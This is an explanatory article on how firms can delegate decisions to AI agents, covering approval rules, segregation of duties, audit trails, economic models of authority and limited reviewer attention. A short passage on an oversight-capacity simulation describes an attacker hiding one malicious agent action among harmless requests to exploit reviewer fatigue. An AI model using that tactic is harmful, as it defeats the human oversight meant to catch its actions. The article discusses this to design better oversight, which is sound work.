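# Redesigning organisations so that AI agents can be given decisions: approval rules, communication and auditability

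## What it means to let an AI agent decide inside a firm

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks and acts in other systems as well as producing text. Firms now use agents to pay invoices, change software and settle customer complaints, all of which used to wait for an employee's decision. Saying that an agent "decides" means only that its output takes effect, for example by sending a refund, without a further choice by a person.

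Many researchers, consultants and vendors hold that letting an AI agent make decisions works only if the firm first redesigns its organisation. This means deliberately changing who does which work, who reports to whom, who may decide what, and how the firm measures and pays people. The claim has stronger and weaker versions, and people who argue about it often have different versions in mind. Telling the versions apart requires some knowledge of how firms delegated decisions before AI, because an agent enters an arrangement designed for people.

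### Delegation before AI

A decision right is the recognised power of a person, role or system to make a given kind of decision for the firm. In a very small company, the owner holds nearly all decision rights. As the company grows, the owner delegates them in writing through job descriptions, which assign kinds of work, and spending limits, which cap what each job can commit. Larger firms collect these limits in a delegation-of-authority schedule. *What is a delegation of authority (DOA) matrix*, a guide from the software vendor Stampli, describes the schedule as a grid of role by transaction type by amount band. One cell might let a department head sign purchase orders up to $25,000. The schedules also cover much more than purchasing. A member of NeuGroup, a network of corporate finance executives, described a policy with more than a dozen sections, including limits on who may open bank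 accounts, move cash, trade currencies or issue debt.

Limits alone would not stop that department head from inventing a supplier and paying it $24,000. Segregation of duties is meant to prevent this by barring any single person or system from both starting and approving the same transaction. The University of Edinburgh's *Segregation of Duties* also separates recording the transaction, reconciling the balances and handling the assets, so that a fraud needs a second person willing to collude. Where an office is too small to split the work, the university requires a detailed supervisory review instead. An audit trail supports all these controls by storing a record from which someone else can work out what happened, under which rule and with whose approval.

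GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, publishes *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) for federal managers, and other organisations may adopt it. Under these standards, managers should delegate authority only as far as the objectives require, and a senior manager who delegates a responsibility remains responsible for it. GAO also expects managers to hold staff to their duties through appraisals and disciplinary action. These rules describe accountability in the ordinary sense, which is the duty of an identifiable person to explain a decision and bear its consequences.

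A firm's paperwork describes formal authority, the official right to decide or approve. Real authority, meaning actual control over the outcome, tends to go to whoever has the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) takes this distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole. For example, a finance director who signs off two hundred payments in an afternoon has formal authority over all of them, but has real authority only over the few, perhaps three, that they know enough about to judge.

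### What an agent changes

Software has acted for firms for decades. A payroll system pays thousands of people without a signature on each payment, and GAO regards automated controls as generally more reliable than manual ones because they leave less room for human error. Payroll software applies a formula that someone wrote and tested, whereas an AI agent interprets a supplier's email and picks an action that nobody may have listed in advance.

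An agent also does this quickly and many times over. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. The median OpenAI employee ran 2.5 hours on the day measured, and about two-thirds of users on outside organisations' accounts never had two tasks running together during the week studied. Still, a rule that a person must look at everything would be hard to follow for the heaviest users. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), designers have yet to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

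The easy way to connect an AI agent to a firm's systems is through an employee's own login, which lets the agent do whatever that employee can. Finance offices have long prohibited employees from sharing logins. Northern Arizona University's rule is that anyone with electronic approval authority may "under no circumstance" share a password, and NIST, the US standards institute, treats shared credentials as a breach of the basic principle that a system should verify who is attempting a transaction. If an agent pays invoices through a clerk's login, the audit trail shows the clerk as having paid them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST is exploring logs that trace each action to the agent's own identity and from there to the person who delegated the permissions.

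Nobody can discipline an agent, either. It has no salary, licence or reputation to lose, and a supplier who suffers from its mistake cannot sue it. A manager can correct it or switch it off, which may prevent another error, but that doesn't make anyone answerable for the mistake it has already made. The nearest precedent is outsourcing. GAO lets managers hire an outside company to run a process, but the managers remain responsible for the controls over it. The outside company has signed a contract and has assets, though, so the managers can recover something from it. With an agent, all the responsibility has to fall on people and firms, and somebody has to work out which ones.

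*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory paper on accountability, describes another, slower danger, which it calls rule debt. Decision rules gradually move from policies and people's heads into agents' instructions, where no one owns them, tests them or tracks their versions.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a fictional manufacturer, Alder Pumps, receives 3,000 supplier invoices a month. Its accounts-payable team, which pays suppliers, has four clerks and a manager. Alder installs an agent that reads each invoice, matches it to the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, and then proposes or makes the payment, depending on its permissions. The manager must approve any payment above $10,000, under a rule that predates the agent.

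Alder receives an invoice by email for 120 valves. It ordered them at $150 each, or $18,000, but the supplier has billed $154 each, or $18,480, and asks for payment into a new bank account. Before Alder pays, a person or software has to decide nine things.

1. Is this a genuine invoice from a supplier that Alder uses? A clerk used to judge this by eye.
2. Which order does it belong to? The supplier has left off the order number, and Alder has two open orders for valves.
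3. Is the extra $480 acceptable? The buyer who negotiated the price could accept it, dispute it or ask for a credit note.
4. Did the goods arrive in usable condition? The warehouse record shows 120 valves, but a count is not an inspection.
5. Which budget bears the cost? The clerk assigns an account code, and a wrong one distorts some department's figures.
6. Is the new bank account really the supplier's? A careful clerk rings the supplier on a number already on file, since changed bank details are a standard method of fraud.
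7. When should Alder pay? The supplier offers 2% off for payment within ten days, worth about $370, but the treasurer may want to keep the cash.
8. Should the money go? At this size, the manager consents or refuses.
9. Was the payment right? Somebody later reconciles the accounts, checks a sample, and decides whether anything needs to change.

Most of these are trivial on most invoices, but spending even one minute on each invoice would take the manager fifty hours a month, which is why the agent is attractive. A wrong answer on the price costs Alder $480 and leads to an awkward phone call, while a wrong answer on the bank account costs $18,480, probably for good. For this reason, GAO prefers preventive controls to what it calls "pay and chase".

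Some of the decisions are also made earlier. If Alder tells the agent to accept price differences of up to 3%, the extra $480 (2.7%) goes through without anyone looking at it. If the limit is 2%, the agent stops it. Whoever set the limit made that decision months ago for every invoice, possibly without noticing that it was a decision about money.

An agent's permissions matter as much as its judgment. An agent running on the manager's login could both accept the new bank details and release the payment, which segregation of duties exists to prevent. If the agent can only propose payments, the manager keeps formal authority, but real authority may still pass to the agent if the manager sees only its one-line summary.

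Alder needs an approval rule, a written rule that sorts the agent's actions into those it may take alone, those that need a named person's consent, and those it must never take. The approver is the person whose consent the rule requires. Escalation means passing a case from the agent to a person, and the agent, a monitoring program or that person can start it.

Deloitte's *Hands off the task, eyes on the outcome* describes a consumer-products company where Deloitte's own invoice agents handled 92% of invoices from input to approval or rejection without human interaction. It also mentions that people at Deloitte review and verify the agents' recommendations, so it is unclear how much of the human work disappeared and how much moved to Deloitte.

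### Structure, role clarity and shared goals

Advice on redesign usually comes down to approval rules, communication and auditability. These terms are vague until they are applied to a specific case, such as the invoice agent.

Structure is the arrangement of work, reporting lines and powers. Alder has to decide whether finance or IT owns the agent, who can switch it off on a Sunday, and whether the person who changes suppliers' bank details works outside the team that pays those suppliers. It also has to decide what the four clerks will do. They might keep their current jobs and use the agent as a tool, or Alder could make a bigger change and give each of them one kind of exception to handle.

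Role clarity is how well people know what they are responsible for, what they may decide and whom they answer to. One test is to ask a clerk, the buyer, the manager and the IT administrator separately who answers for a payment to the wrong account, and see whether they give the same name. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* separates accountability for using an agent's output from accountability for building and tuning the agent. At Alder, the accounts-payable manager might answer for using the output and a finance-systems analyst for building and tuning the agent. McKinsey expects the two roles to merge as agents take over more of a workflow. That would make it easier to name who is responsible, but it would weaken segregation of duties, because the person who sets the agent's price tolerance would also vouch for the payments it allows through.

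*Redrawing the AI Map* deals with rules that a firm could write down, but written roles do not cover everything. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of people who worked alongside a team agent, found that broadly capable agents missed unwritten norms, cluttered shared documents and chats, and left colleagues to clean up. Alder's clerks may all know that one elderly supplier is always honest but always forgets the order number, which the agent cannot know unless someone writes it down.

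Shared goals need the most care, because an agent does not share a goal the way a colleague does. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate* (2025) notes that management sets a company's goals, while an agent's goals come from its user or provider. For Alder, "shared" can only mean that the agent's instructions and the staff's targets favour the same outcomes. Suppose the agent's instructions reward prompt payment, the treasurer's bonus rewards holding cash, and the clerks' targets count invoices closed per day. The agent will pay early, to the treasurer's annoyance, and the clerks will have every reason to approve its exceptions without checking them. *Redesigning Operating Models for Agentic AI at Scale* (2026), from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, recommends defining outcomes before deploying agents. GAO's older, general guidance similarly asks managers to define objectives in specific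 and measurable terms before designing controls.

### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version, the necessity version, is that delegation to agents fails unless the firm is redesigned first. Its main proponents are consultancies. McKinsey's *How agentic AI challenges four rules your organization runs on* argues that firms cannot layer AI onto old processes, and that "vague decision rights and implicit accountability become liabilities" once software acts without waiting for permission. Boston Consulting Group's (BCG) *Design Your Company for AI, Not AI for Your Company* (Kataeva, Beauchene and colleagues, 2026) says that becoming an AI-first company requires "a ground-up redesign of structure and processes". Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* refers to a "total rewrite" of the operating model. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *How to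 rebuild the enterprise for the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that even promising trials cannot scale without a new operating model.

McKinsey and BCG sell redesign services, which is a reason to want evidence from somebody else, even if they are right. They also don't consistently maintain that AI fails without redesign. The McKinsey essay concedes that "None of us has the answers yet", and Kataeva and colleagues say that inserting AI into an unchanged company brings "incremental gains", which are small but not a failure.

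That concession belongs to the gains version, which holds that redesign raises the benefit of delegating but that firms can delegate without it. Johnston and colleagues take this position, writing that agents can already perform tasks within existing processes, while the largest gains from a general-purpose technology often arrive when firms reorganise around it. Their precedent is factory electrification, as described in Paul David's 1990 history. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the same factory layout. The larger gains came decades later, when small motors let them rearrange the floor. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel is loose, because trying out a new agent workflow costs far less than rebuilding a plant. Several of them also have an interest in this view because they work for OpenAI, which does better if customers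 expect agents to be useful straight away.

On the discovery version, redesign follows from use and nobody can plan it first. This view is much older than AI agents. In *An Improvisational Model of Change Management*, Orlikowski and Hofman (1996) argued that the changes brought by a technology as open-ended as groupware, the shared-work software of the time, are difficult to define in advance. They distinguished changes that managers anticipate, changes that emerge as people use the system, and changes that managers introduce in response to an opportunity or a breakdown. Orlikowski's *Improvising Organizational Transformation Over Time* followed one organisation for two years and found a series of small but significant changes that grew out of staff adapting the software to their work. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick now applies this view to AI. In One Useful Thing's *Making AI Work*,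 he argues that no one has a playbook for fitting AI into a particular company, so firms have to find new ways of working by experiment.

Mollick also thinks that company-wide gains require new incentives and processes. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) draws on research that supports two compatible ideas: value requires organisational change, and firms keep discovering uses after they get access. But if firms learn what to change only by using agents, those advised to change first cannot do it well.

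The conflict is less clear-cut than this, for two reasons. First, granting an agent a decision right already changes who may decide what, so on a loose reading the necessity version is true by definition. To be worth testing, it has to mean that new jobs, reporting lines or targets must be in place before the agent starts. Second, Alder's agent can send $18,480 to a thief, which is a more serious mistake than wasting people's afternoons with a badly set-up groupware database. GAO tells managers to assess the risks of a significant change, and revise their controls where necessary, before they start a new programme. Alder could follow that advice for bank details and still leave everyone's job unchanged until it had watched the agent for six months. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* similarly recommends that agents earn autonomy through a step-by-step release of capabilities.

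It would be strong evidence against the necessity version if firms gave agents real decisions, left jobs, reporting lines and targets unchanged, and saw no increase in costly errors. Testing the gains version requires comparing similar firms or teams that did and did not reorganise, ideally assigned at random. For the discovery version, the useful evidence is dated records showing what each firm planned, what it changed, and whether it made the change before or after people had used the agents.

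## Theory: who should hold authority and when approval is worth its cost

The economics of delegation starts from the limits on managers' attention. Herbert Simon argued that managers cannot gather and weigh everything that bears on a decision, so they settle for an option that is good enough. Jay Galbraith applied this to organisational structure, arguing that a firm has to match its capacity for processing information to the amount its work generates. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the choice this creates. A firm can bring the knowledge to whoever holds the decision right, which takes time and loses detail, or give the decision right to whoever has the knowledge, whose aims may differ from the firm's.

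At Alder Pumps, the buyer knows why the valves cost $4 more than agreed, but the manager doesn't. The buyer can either explain the reason to the manager or make the decision about the invoice. An AI agent that has read the order, the delivery record and the supplier's emails may also know more about the invoice than the manager does. That is a reason to let the agent decide, but it might not decide as Alder would want.

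### Why an uninformed boss says yes

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this trade-off with a boss and a subordinate who looks for a project on the boss's behalf. There are at least three candidate projects, which look identical at first. Each would affect the boss's profit and the subordinate's private benefits, such as new skills, an easier job or a chance to look good. Doing nothing brings both people zero. For each person, at least one project is so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing.

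The boss would gain B from her favourite project and, on average, αB from the subordinate's favourite. The subordinate would gain b from his own favourite and, on average, βb from hers. Aghion and Tirole call α and β congruence parameters, and both are above 0 and at most 1.

The boss and the subordinate then each choose how hard to study the candidates. The subordinate learns all the payoffs with probability e and otherwise learns nothing, while the boss learns them with probability E. Raising either probability takes effort, and the last few percentage points take the most. The subordinate then makes a proposal, and the boss, who has formal authority, decides.

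If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she isn't, she can pick blindly, which loses money on average, refuse everything, which earns zero, or approve his proposal, which earns αB on average. So she approves it. She isn't being lazy or gullible, because approving is the best she can do with what she knows. Their expected payoffs are:

Boss: E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

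Subordinate: E × β × b + (1 − E) × e × b − the cost of his effort

The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e.

The boss keeps studying until the cost of a little more certainty equals its benefit, which is (1 − αe) × B. If B is $100, α is 0.8 and e is 0.6, being informed is worth $52 to her. If α and e both rise to 0.95, it is worth less than $10. She therefore checks less when her subordinate usually knows the answer and usually wants what she wants. His incentive to research a proposal is (1 − E) × b, which shrinks as she interferes more, because she is more likely to overrule him.

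She could also give him the formal authority. With E at 0.3 and the other numbers still at 0.8 and 0.6, she expects $63.60 before effort costs if she keeps the authority and $60 if she gives it away. The $3.60 difference comes entirely from cases where both are informed and disagree. But a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to do the research. If e rises from 0.6 to 0.7 as a result, she expects $65 from giving the authority away, which is more than the $63.60 she expects from keeping it.

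Approving proposals unread is no longer the best policy if a plausible project would lose the boss money. Aghion and Tirole note that if the subordinate can prove facts about the projects, the boss can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the losing one. This lets her avoid the worst project, though she still can't identify the best. Alder's manager could do the same by refusing any payment to a new bank account until the file contains a record of a phone call to the supplier.

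### Congruence as a measure of shared goals

The parameter α is a measure of shared goals that a firm can estimate. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that boss and subordinate prefer the same one. Alder could take 200 old invoices, ask the treasurer when each should have been paid, and compare the answers with the agent's proposed dates. If they agree on 170, α is 0.85 for payment timing. It might be quite different for disputed prices, so it makes little sense to ask whether an agent shares the firm's goals in general.

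Aghion and Tirole treat congruence as fixed, but mention that a boss might raise it through recruitment, training, career paths, or rules that limit what subordinates may do. They expect bosses to delegate decisions that matter little to them or that they can trust the subordinate to make, and to keep decisions they know well from experience.

Congruence also affects what people tell each other. Suppose a subordinate knows something that would make his boss's research easier. If she holds the authority, he will tell her only when β is greater than e, which means he gains more from her being informed than from getting his own way. Alder's clerks are in a similar position. Writing down which honest suppliers forget their order numbers would improve the AI agent's decisions, but it might also remove the part of the job for which Alder needs the clerks. Extending the model this way gives Alder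 a reason to settle the clerks' future roles before asking them for what they know, but not to draw up a new organisation chart in advance.

### Where an AI agent fits the model badly

The subordinate in the main model receives a constant wage and doesn't respond to money, so an AI agent's lack of a wage makes little difference. The subordinate works for the private benefit b, which includes skills and reputation. An AI agent has no career to advance, so giving it formal authority won't make it try harder. How much it knows depends on the underlying AI model, the data it can reach and the computing time it gets.

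This removes half the case for delegation. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when its bosses supervise more people than they can comfortably handle, because overloaded bosses interfere less and so their subordinates show more initiative. Overloading a person who approves AI proposals doesn't bring that gain in initiative. The remaining benefits of delegation are speed and the approver's saved time.

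The subordinate in the model also admits when he has learned nothing, because choosing blindly could hurt him too. An AI agent can propose a wrong payment as fluently as a right one, so its proposal is weaker evidence that it has found a good option. Approving such proposals unread can lose money on average.

Firms also have less control over an AI agent's congruence. *Behavioural feasible set* calls this "stacked delegation", because the firm delegates to a system whose limits the vendor has already set. Its scenario experiments compared Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the business context gave it a legitimate reason to. It also ranked stakeholders' interests differently. The scenarios were management dilemmas.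 A vendor's values probably have little bearing on a 2% price tolerance, but they might have more bearing on whether to cut off a struggling supplier.

The people around the agent still have careers and limited energy. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that can give authority either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the firm wants, but the person needs a reason to find out what each choice would bring. When the firm needs that effort, it becomes more likely to give the person the authority, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. Similarly, Aghion and Tirole's subordinate does less research when he expects someone to overrule him. If Alder's agent settles every price dispute, the buyer has little reason to keep up with valve prices, and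 Alder may lack that knowledge when the agent gets a dispute wrong.

### A simple rule for when review pays

Suppose the agent proposes a payment. Let p be the probability that the payment is wrong and L the loss if a wrong payment goes out. The catch rate, q, is the share of wrong proposals that the approver notices and stops. The cost of a review, c, includes the approver's time and the delay.

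Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it falls to (1 − q) × p × L, but Alder also pays c. Review is therefore worth its cost when:

q × p × L > c, or equivalently L > c ÷ (p × q)

In an invented example, an agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and a manager's review catches 60% of those errors. Each review costs $6, made up of $5 for five minutes of the manager's time at $60 an hour and $1 for the delay. Review is worth its cost only when an error would lose more than $500, which is 6 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6). If fatigue cuts the catch rate to 20%, the threshold rises to $1,500. The threshold therefore depends heavily on quantities that few approval policies mention.

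| Situation | Error probability | Catch rate | Cost of review | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive manager | 2% | 60% | $6 | $500 |
| Tired manager | 2% | 20% | $6 | $1,500 |
| More accurate agent | 0.5% | 60% | $6 | $2,000 |
| Very accurate agent | 0.1% | 60% | $6 | $10,000 |
| New bank details, checked by phone | 5% | 95% | $15 | $316 |

Alder's existing $10,000 limit would suit an agent that is wrong once in a thousand invoices. At a 2% error rate, leaving a $9,000 invoice unreviewed saves $6 but costs $108 in expected losses. The phone call has a low threshold despite its price because it is used for a riskier kind of invoice and nearly always works. Alder would probably do better with a separate rule for each risk than with a single limit.

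The approval limit and the manager's catch rate also affect each other. A limit of $500 sends the manager more invoices, which may tire them, lower their catch rate and push the sensible limit up towards $1,500. At $1,500 the manager has fewer invoices to check, so the catch rate recovers and the sensible limit falls again. Alder needs to know the catch rate at the workload its chosen limit creates, and it can't measure that before the agent is running.

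Adding a second approver may not fix this. Aghion and Tirole find that when several bosses share the benefit of checking, each is tempted to leave it to the others. If the burden of checking rises with the square of the effort put in, the bosses as a group end up less informed than a single boss would be.

### What the rule leaves out

The $500 figure assumes that a wrong payment loses the whole invoice amount. On the $18,480 valve invoice, a wrong price loses only $480. With the attentive manager's numbers, reviewing the price saves an expected $5.76, slightly less than the review costs, while reviewing the bank account saves about $222. If the approval screen shows only the total, the manager can't tell which one is worth five minutes.

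The rule also assumes that the approver never rejects a correct payment. Suppose the manager wrongly rejects 5% of correct payments, and each rejection costs $100 in late fees and lost discounts. That adds $4.90 to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold from $500 to about $908.

Irreversible errors are a bigger problem. Over thousands of invoices, Alder can treat a 2% chance of losing $600 as a cost of $12 because the losses average out. It can't do that with a loss that would leave it unable to pay wages. Nor can it rely on checking afterwards, which is often cheaper, when an error can't be reversed. Aghion and Tirole call the reversible case contingent delegation, where the subordinate acts without permission and the boss reverses the decision only if the damage exceeds the cost of reversing it. This works for a wrong account code, which Alder can correct at the end of the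 month, but not for money sent to a thief.

The calculation also fails when errors are correlated. An error rate of 2% on 3,000 invoices a month means sixty errors. These might be unrelated, or they might all come from one misread template used by a single supplier. If they are linked, catching one lets Alder stop the other fifty-nine, so checking a $90 invoice can be worth far more than $90. However, an approver who misses the first error will probably miss the rest. If approval depended only on amount, approvers would never see a fault confined to small invoices, and a thief who learned of the limit would bill just under it, at $499. Alder therefore has good reason to check a random sample of invoices below the limit too.

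### Finding out how good the agent is

The rule treats p as known, although nobody knows it when the agent is first deployed. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, offer a way to decide which answers may go out without human review that doesn't rely on trusting the AI's own assessment. In their set-up, one AI component proposes an answer and another scores it, sending it back for revision if the score is too low. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed. If no attempt reaches that score, the case goes to a person.

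Before launch, the firm runs the system on pilot tasks, and experts grade the answers that each candidate rule would have released. A rule qualifies only if it releases so few errors that the result would be unlikely if its true error rate were above the firm's tolerance, after a correction for testing many rules. The firm then adopts the qualifying rule that releases the most answers. This guarantees, at a confidence level the firm chooses, that the error rate among released answers stays within the tolerance.

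For a single rule, the firm needs 59 marked answers in a row with no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. For a tolerance of 1%, it needs 299. Real systems make some errors, and the number of expert judgments needed then depends on the margin between the true error rate and the tolerance. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number. Cho and Sun also prove that no procedure can avoid this relationship, even with unlimited extra runs of the AI, because those runs don't show whether an expert would accept the answers.

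In a test on questions about financial reports, with a 5% error tolerance, the method raised the share of new questions answered without a person from 2.50% to 24.17% as expert judgments accumulated, with about 1.20% of the released answers wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high AI scores either exceeded the tolerance or released at most 1.30% of answers. Even with the method, people still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions.

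The guarantee has two weaknesses for Alder. It limits the proportion of errors rather than their cost, so a $50 mistake counts the same as a $50,000 one. It also assumes that pilot tasks are independent, that later tasks resemble them, and that the system stays fixed. If a vendor updates the model, Alder needs a new pilot.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, adjusts the AI's authority as new evidence about its changing reliability comes in. The firm's action is a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from an independently validated process. If the AI recommends holding $1 million in cash, the validated process recommends $600,000, and the AI's weight is 0.25, the firm holds $700,000. The weight depends on the AI's track record and on Bayesian estimates, which combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. Dixon does not treat the AI's stated confidence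 as a measure of trust.

In Dixon's simulations, this policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler policy that quickly returned to the existing process did better. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the adaptive policy, because the score measures the objective that policy is designed to maximise.

Alder could adjust the approval threshold, since it can't pay 25% of an invoice to a suspicious bank account. Suppose its initial estimate of the agent's error rate counts as much as having seen two errors in 100 invoices. The manager then reviews 400 more and finds two errors. If Alder assumes the manager caught every error, the total is four in 500, or 0.8%, and the threshold rises from $500 to $1,250. But if the tired manager catches only 20% of errors, the 400 invoices probably contained about ten, and the estimate should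 rise from 2% to 2.4%. An approver who misses errors therefore makes the agent look more accurate than it is, and a firm that adjusts authority automatically will give the agent more authority as a result.

### Limited attention and the temptation not to check

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a coding agent whose riskier actions go to a person for approval, with each request using up some of that person's attention. In the simulation, the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that floor at the 65th review.

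Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult actions. With a capacity of 25, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best escalation rate was 72%. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless requests gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless requests.

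Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says that the main result follows from that assumption. The simulation therefore doesn't justify sending 64% of Alder's actions to a manager. It does show that if attention declines this way, requiring approval for every action can be less safe than letting some through without it.

Even an approver with plenty of energy may choose not to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result unchecked, or give it to an AI and verify the result. The worker's gain from verifying has the same form as the approval rule: the chance of an AI error, times the chance of catching it, times the value of fixing it, minus the time and effort of checking. But here the value is what the fix is worth to the worker, which is usually less than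 it is worth to the firm.

Their illustrative values show how a better AI can leave the firm worse off. In the example, a worker is bad at spotting AI errors but gets 75% of tasks right by hand. The worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and loses 1 to the effort of working by hand, for an expected payoff of 3.5. Relying on an AI that is right 65% of the time takes no effort but yields only 3.1, so the worker ignores it. If the AI improves to 70%, relying on it yields 3.8, and the worker sensibly hands over the task without checking. The firm gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the loss from effort, so its expected payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2 when the worker switches to the AI.

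The switch is sudden because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Adding a cost that rises with heavier delegation makes the switch gradual, but workers still delegate too much. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for observable verification makes them check more. At Alder, though, the observable part might be how long a screen stays open, and an approver can leave it open without reading anything.

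Huang and colleagues used records from one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases to show how a firm could estimate the model. The clinician was fully correct on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI help, and the AI alone was fully correct on 36.8%. With AI help, the clinician's time per case fell by about a third. In the model's terms, the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. One person's results can't establish a general effect, and Huang and colleagues present them only as an illustration. Their conference slides list learning, loss of skill and teamwork among the things the model leaves out.

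### Will firm boundaries follow accountability?

So far, Alder has borne the loss from a wrong payment. If a vendor agreed to cover it, L would shrink and Alder would have less reason to review. *Redrawing the AI Map* presents a theory in which what firms outsource depends on two related quantities: how much it costs to verify an output, and how far responsibility for it can pass to someone else.

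Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. AI agents make it cheaper to find and combine outside services, which should lead firms to buy in more of their work. According to the theory, firms have less reason to do this where outputs are hard to verify or responsibility can't be transferred. Reading the figures off an invoice is easy to check, and a vendor can guarantee its accuracy, so a firm can buy it as a component. Audit sign-off stays with the accountable organisation. In procurement, a firm may buy a risk score for a supplier, but named people inside the firm still approve the supplier.

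Work can be easy to check even when responsibility for it is hard to transfer. A lawyer, for example, can easily check every citation in a brief and still be responsible for the filing. If only ease of checking mattered, better checking tools would be enough to move the work outside. The theory predicts that sign-off will stay where it is until professional rules, insurance or certification allow responsibility to move too.

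As a forecast, however, the theory is hard to disprove. A firm may have all its computing done elsewhere and still count as "integrated" if it controls the evidence, review and sign-off. If it gives up that control when it shouldn't, this counts as a misconfiguration, so a contrary case is treated as the firm's mistake rather than as evidence against the theory. The consumer-products company whose invoices Deloitte's agents approve or reject could fit either way, because invoice approval may take little effort to verify, or the company may have outsourced something it should have kept. The paper's examples can't settle such cases, since its authors chose and classified them and present them as illustrations rather than tests.

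A fair test would measure the effort of verification and the allocation of responsibility before looking at what firms outsource. *Redrawing the AI Map* suggests measures such as the expert time needed to check an output and the liability caps in vendor contracts. Its predictions about timing are easier to refute. It predicts that as checking takes less effort and insurers or certifiers appear, firms will outsource the execution of a task before the final commitment. After a serious failure, it expects customers to take back control of evidence, review and sign-off first, even if outside software continues to do the work. It also predicts that firms that outsourced accountable work without keeping those controls will build up more rule debt in their agents' instructions.

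## Statistics and surveys across many firms

### Electric motors and computers

Economists made a version of the redesign argument long before AI agents existed. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David used the history of factory electrification to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about twenty more years to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

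The delay arose because owners with a working steam engine, and the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine, had little reason to scrap them. Rearranging the floor around small electric motors made most sense in a new factory. Fast-growing industries were building new factories anyway, so they electrified first. This history fits the gains version of the redesign claim and gives a reason to expect old firms to have more trouble than young ones.

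In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked for a similar pattern with computers. They combined data on about 300 large American firms with a survey of how the firms organised work, including how much they used self-managing teams and let workers choose their own methods. They were looking for complements, investments that each raise the return on the other.

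Suppose an invoice agent alone would be worth $20,000 a year to Alder Pumps, and new roles for the clerks alone would cost it $10,000 in disruption, but the two together would be worth $60,000. If Alder tried them one at a time, the agent would seem mediocre and the new roles would seem like a mistake. Bresnahan and his co-authors found signs of this kind of relationship. Computers, decentralised work and skilled staff tended to appear in the same firms, and productivity was higher where they appeared together. However, the data on how the firms organised work came from a single point in time, so the researchers couldn't establish which change came first, which is the difference between the necessity version and the discovery version.

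### Early losses in American factories

If reorganising takes time and money, a firm's productivity should fall after it adopts a new technology, while staff learn and rearrange their work, and later rise above its starting point. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for it among tens of thousands of American manufacturers, using Census Bureau surveys that recorded AI use in 2017 and 2021.

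The researchers counted machine vision, sales forecasting, equipment maintenance and similar uses of prediction as AI. About 23% of plants used at least one of these by 2021. The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index and estimated how performance differed when the index was one standard deviation higher, which is a fairly ordinary difference between plants. The estimated difference in performance depended heavily on the comparison they used.

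| Comparison | Measure | Difference with more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| All plants, allowing only for other analytics software | Value added | About 10% higher |
| Plants alike in size, industry, management, age and equipment | Productivity | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Value added | About 2% lower |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having expertise on site | Productivity | About 44% lower |

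The first row shows an advantage for AI because large, well-equipped plants use more AI and also produce more. When similar plants were compared, the advantage became a small loss.

The 44% estimate comes from an attempt to find plants that used AI for reasons other than expected gains. Plant managers had listed obstacles to using AI, and plants whose managers did not list a lack of AI expertise used somewhat more of it. The estimate applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on this obstacle, about 3% of the sample. These plants were less likely than average to have highly digitised information or to share a site with headquarters. McElheran and colleagues don't regard the estimate as typical.

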